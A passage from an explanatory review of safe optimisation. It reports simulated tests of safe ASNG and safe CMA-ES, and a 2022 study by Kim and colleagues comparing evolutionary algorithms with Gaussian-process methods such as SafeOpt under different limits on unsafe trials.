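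The tests used 10, 25 and 50 switches, with 25 runs per problem, and a run ended if it reached 100 unsafe trials. In one group of problems, better settings also tended to be safer, and safe ASNG typically had no unsafe trials. But with 50 switches, it ran out of time on a function that rewards an unbroken row of "on" switches from the left. In a second group, better performance conflicted with safety. There, the comparison methods reached the limit of 100 unsafe trials on three of the four functions, but safe ASNG did not.

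#### What the tests assume

All tests of safe CMA-ES and safe ASNG were simulations that made two helpful assumptions. One was that safety readings contain no noise. Unlike LoSBO, these methods do not account for measurement error, so a reading that is too high could lead them to test an unsafe candidate.

The other assumption is that unsafe trials still return their readings. Both algorithms use those readings to estimate L and to rank the candidates. If a crash prevented a trial from returning readings, they would lose information about the region where the safety function crosses its limit. The simulated failures also did not remove test units, so every round was the same size. The tests therefore do not show how well either method would perform with the shrinking number of test units that Allmendinger and Knowles studied.

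### Evolutionary and Gaussian-process methods compared

The 2022 paper by Kim and colleagues was the first to compare evolutionary methods for safe optimisation with methods based on Gaussian processes. It tested six algorithms:

- **Two evolutionary algorithms:** one with violation avoidance and one that ignored safety.
- **SafeOpt and Safe-UCB:** both used the Lipschitz test. Safe-UCB tries the safe setting with the highest upper bound.
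- **Modified SafeOpt and modified Safe-UCB:** both read safety directly from the Gaussian process, without L.

Each algorithm had 100 trials per run and 20 runs per problem. Both test functions had two controls and slightly noisy readings, and a trial was unsafe if its score fell below a threshold. One function had a single peak, and only the top 5% of settings were safe. The other had four peaks of different heights, and Kim and colleagues tested it with two thresholds. The first left 35% of settings safe and connected three of the peaks, while the second left 25% safe and separated all four.

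#### Without a limit on failures

On the single peak, starting with ten safe seeds instead of two helped every algorithm find good settings sooner. Most of the Gaussian-process methods also made fewer unsafe trials, because they had a more accurate model from the start. The evolutionary algorithms made more, because their population size equalled the number of seeds and a larger population explored more widely. Violation avoidance made about as many unsafe trials as the algorithm that ignored safety, or slightly fewer.

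On the four-peak function, the result depended on where the seeds were. When they all lay around the lowest peak, which was always cut off from the others, no algorithm reached the highest peak. When the seeds were split evenly between the two middle peaks, both evolutionary algorithms found the highest peak in some runs, even though unsafe settings surrounded it. With the stricter threshold, they found much better settings than any of the Gaussian-process methods.

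Crossover probably explains much of this success. The middle peaks are at about (−2.9, 2.7) and (2.7, −2.9), and the highest is at (−2.9, −2.9). An offspring of parents on the two middle peaks can inherit −2.9 from each and so reach the highest peak without testing the unsafe settings in between. This works because, on this function, the best value of each control does not depend on the other. On the rugged problems of Allmendinger and Knowles, where the switches affected one another, crossover made lethal offspring more likely. The advantage is therefore likely only if the controls act more or less independently.

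SafeOpt and Safe-UCB barely improved on their starting points on the four-peak function. Both used a single Lipschitz constant, L, for the whole range, and near the edges the function falls by more than 170 points per unit of a single control. With L that high, a measurement 17 points above the threshold guarantees safety only within about 0.1 units of that setting, on a range 10 units wide. Modified SafeOpt made no unsafe trials on this function but settled on one of the middle peaks.

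#### With no failures allowed

Kim and colleagues then set B to zero, so that a run ended at its first unsafe trial. The rankings changed on both functions:

| Function, with ten seeds | No limit on failures | B = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One peak, 5% of settings safe | The modified methods found better settings than the originals | Only SafeOpt and Safe-UCB reached the peak efficiently |
| Four separate peaks, 25% of settings safe | The evolutionary algorithms did best | Modified SafeOpt and modified Safe-UCB did best, and violation avoidance did very badly |

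Violation avoidance failed early in many runs on the four-peak function, and its results varied widely with the location of the seeds. This is unsurprising because the filter does nothing before the first failure.

The strong result for SafeOpt and Safe-UCB on the single peak depended on a value of L that Kim and colleagues calculated from the test function itself. An engineer with a real machine could not do this, and Kim and colleagues warn that the results could be worse without that value.

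They conclude that evolutionary algorithms are not safe optimisers in general but could become so with better filters. That is a reasonable reading of results from two simulated functions with two controls each, but the experiment tested only B = 0 and no limit, leaving out the budgets in between, where such filters are most useful. Violation avoidance might do better for a team with four robots, because it could learn from the first broken robot while three were still working.
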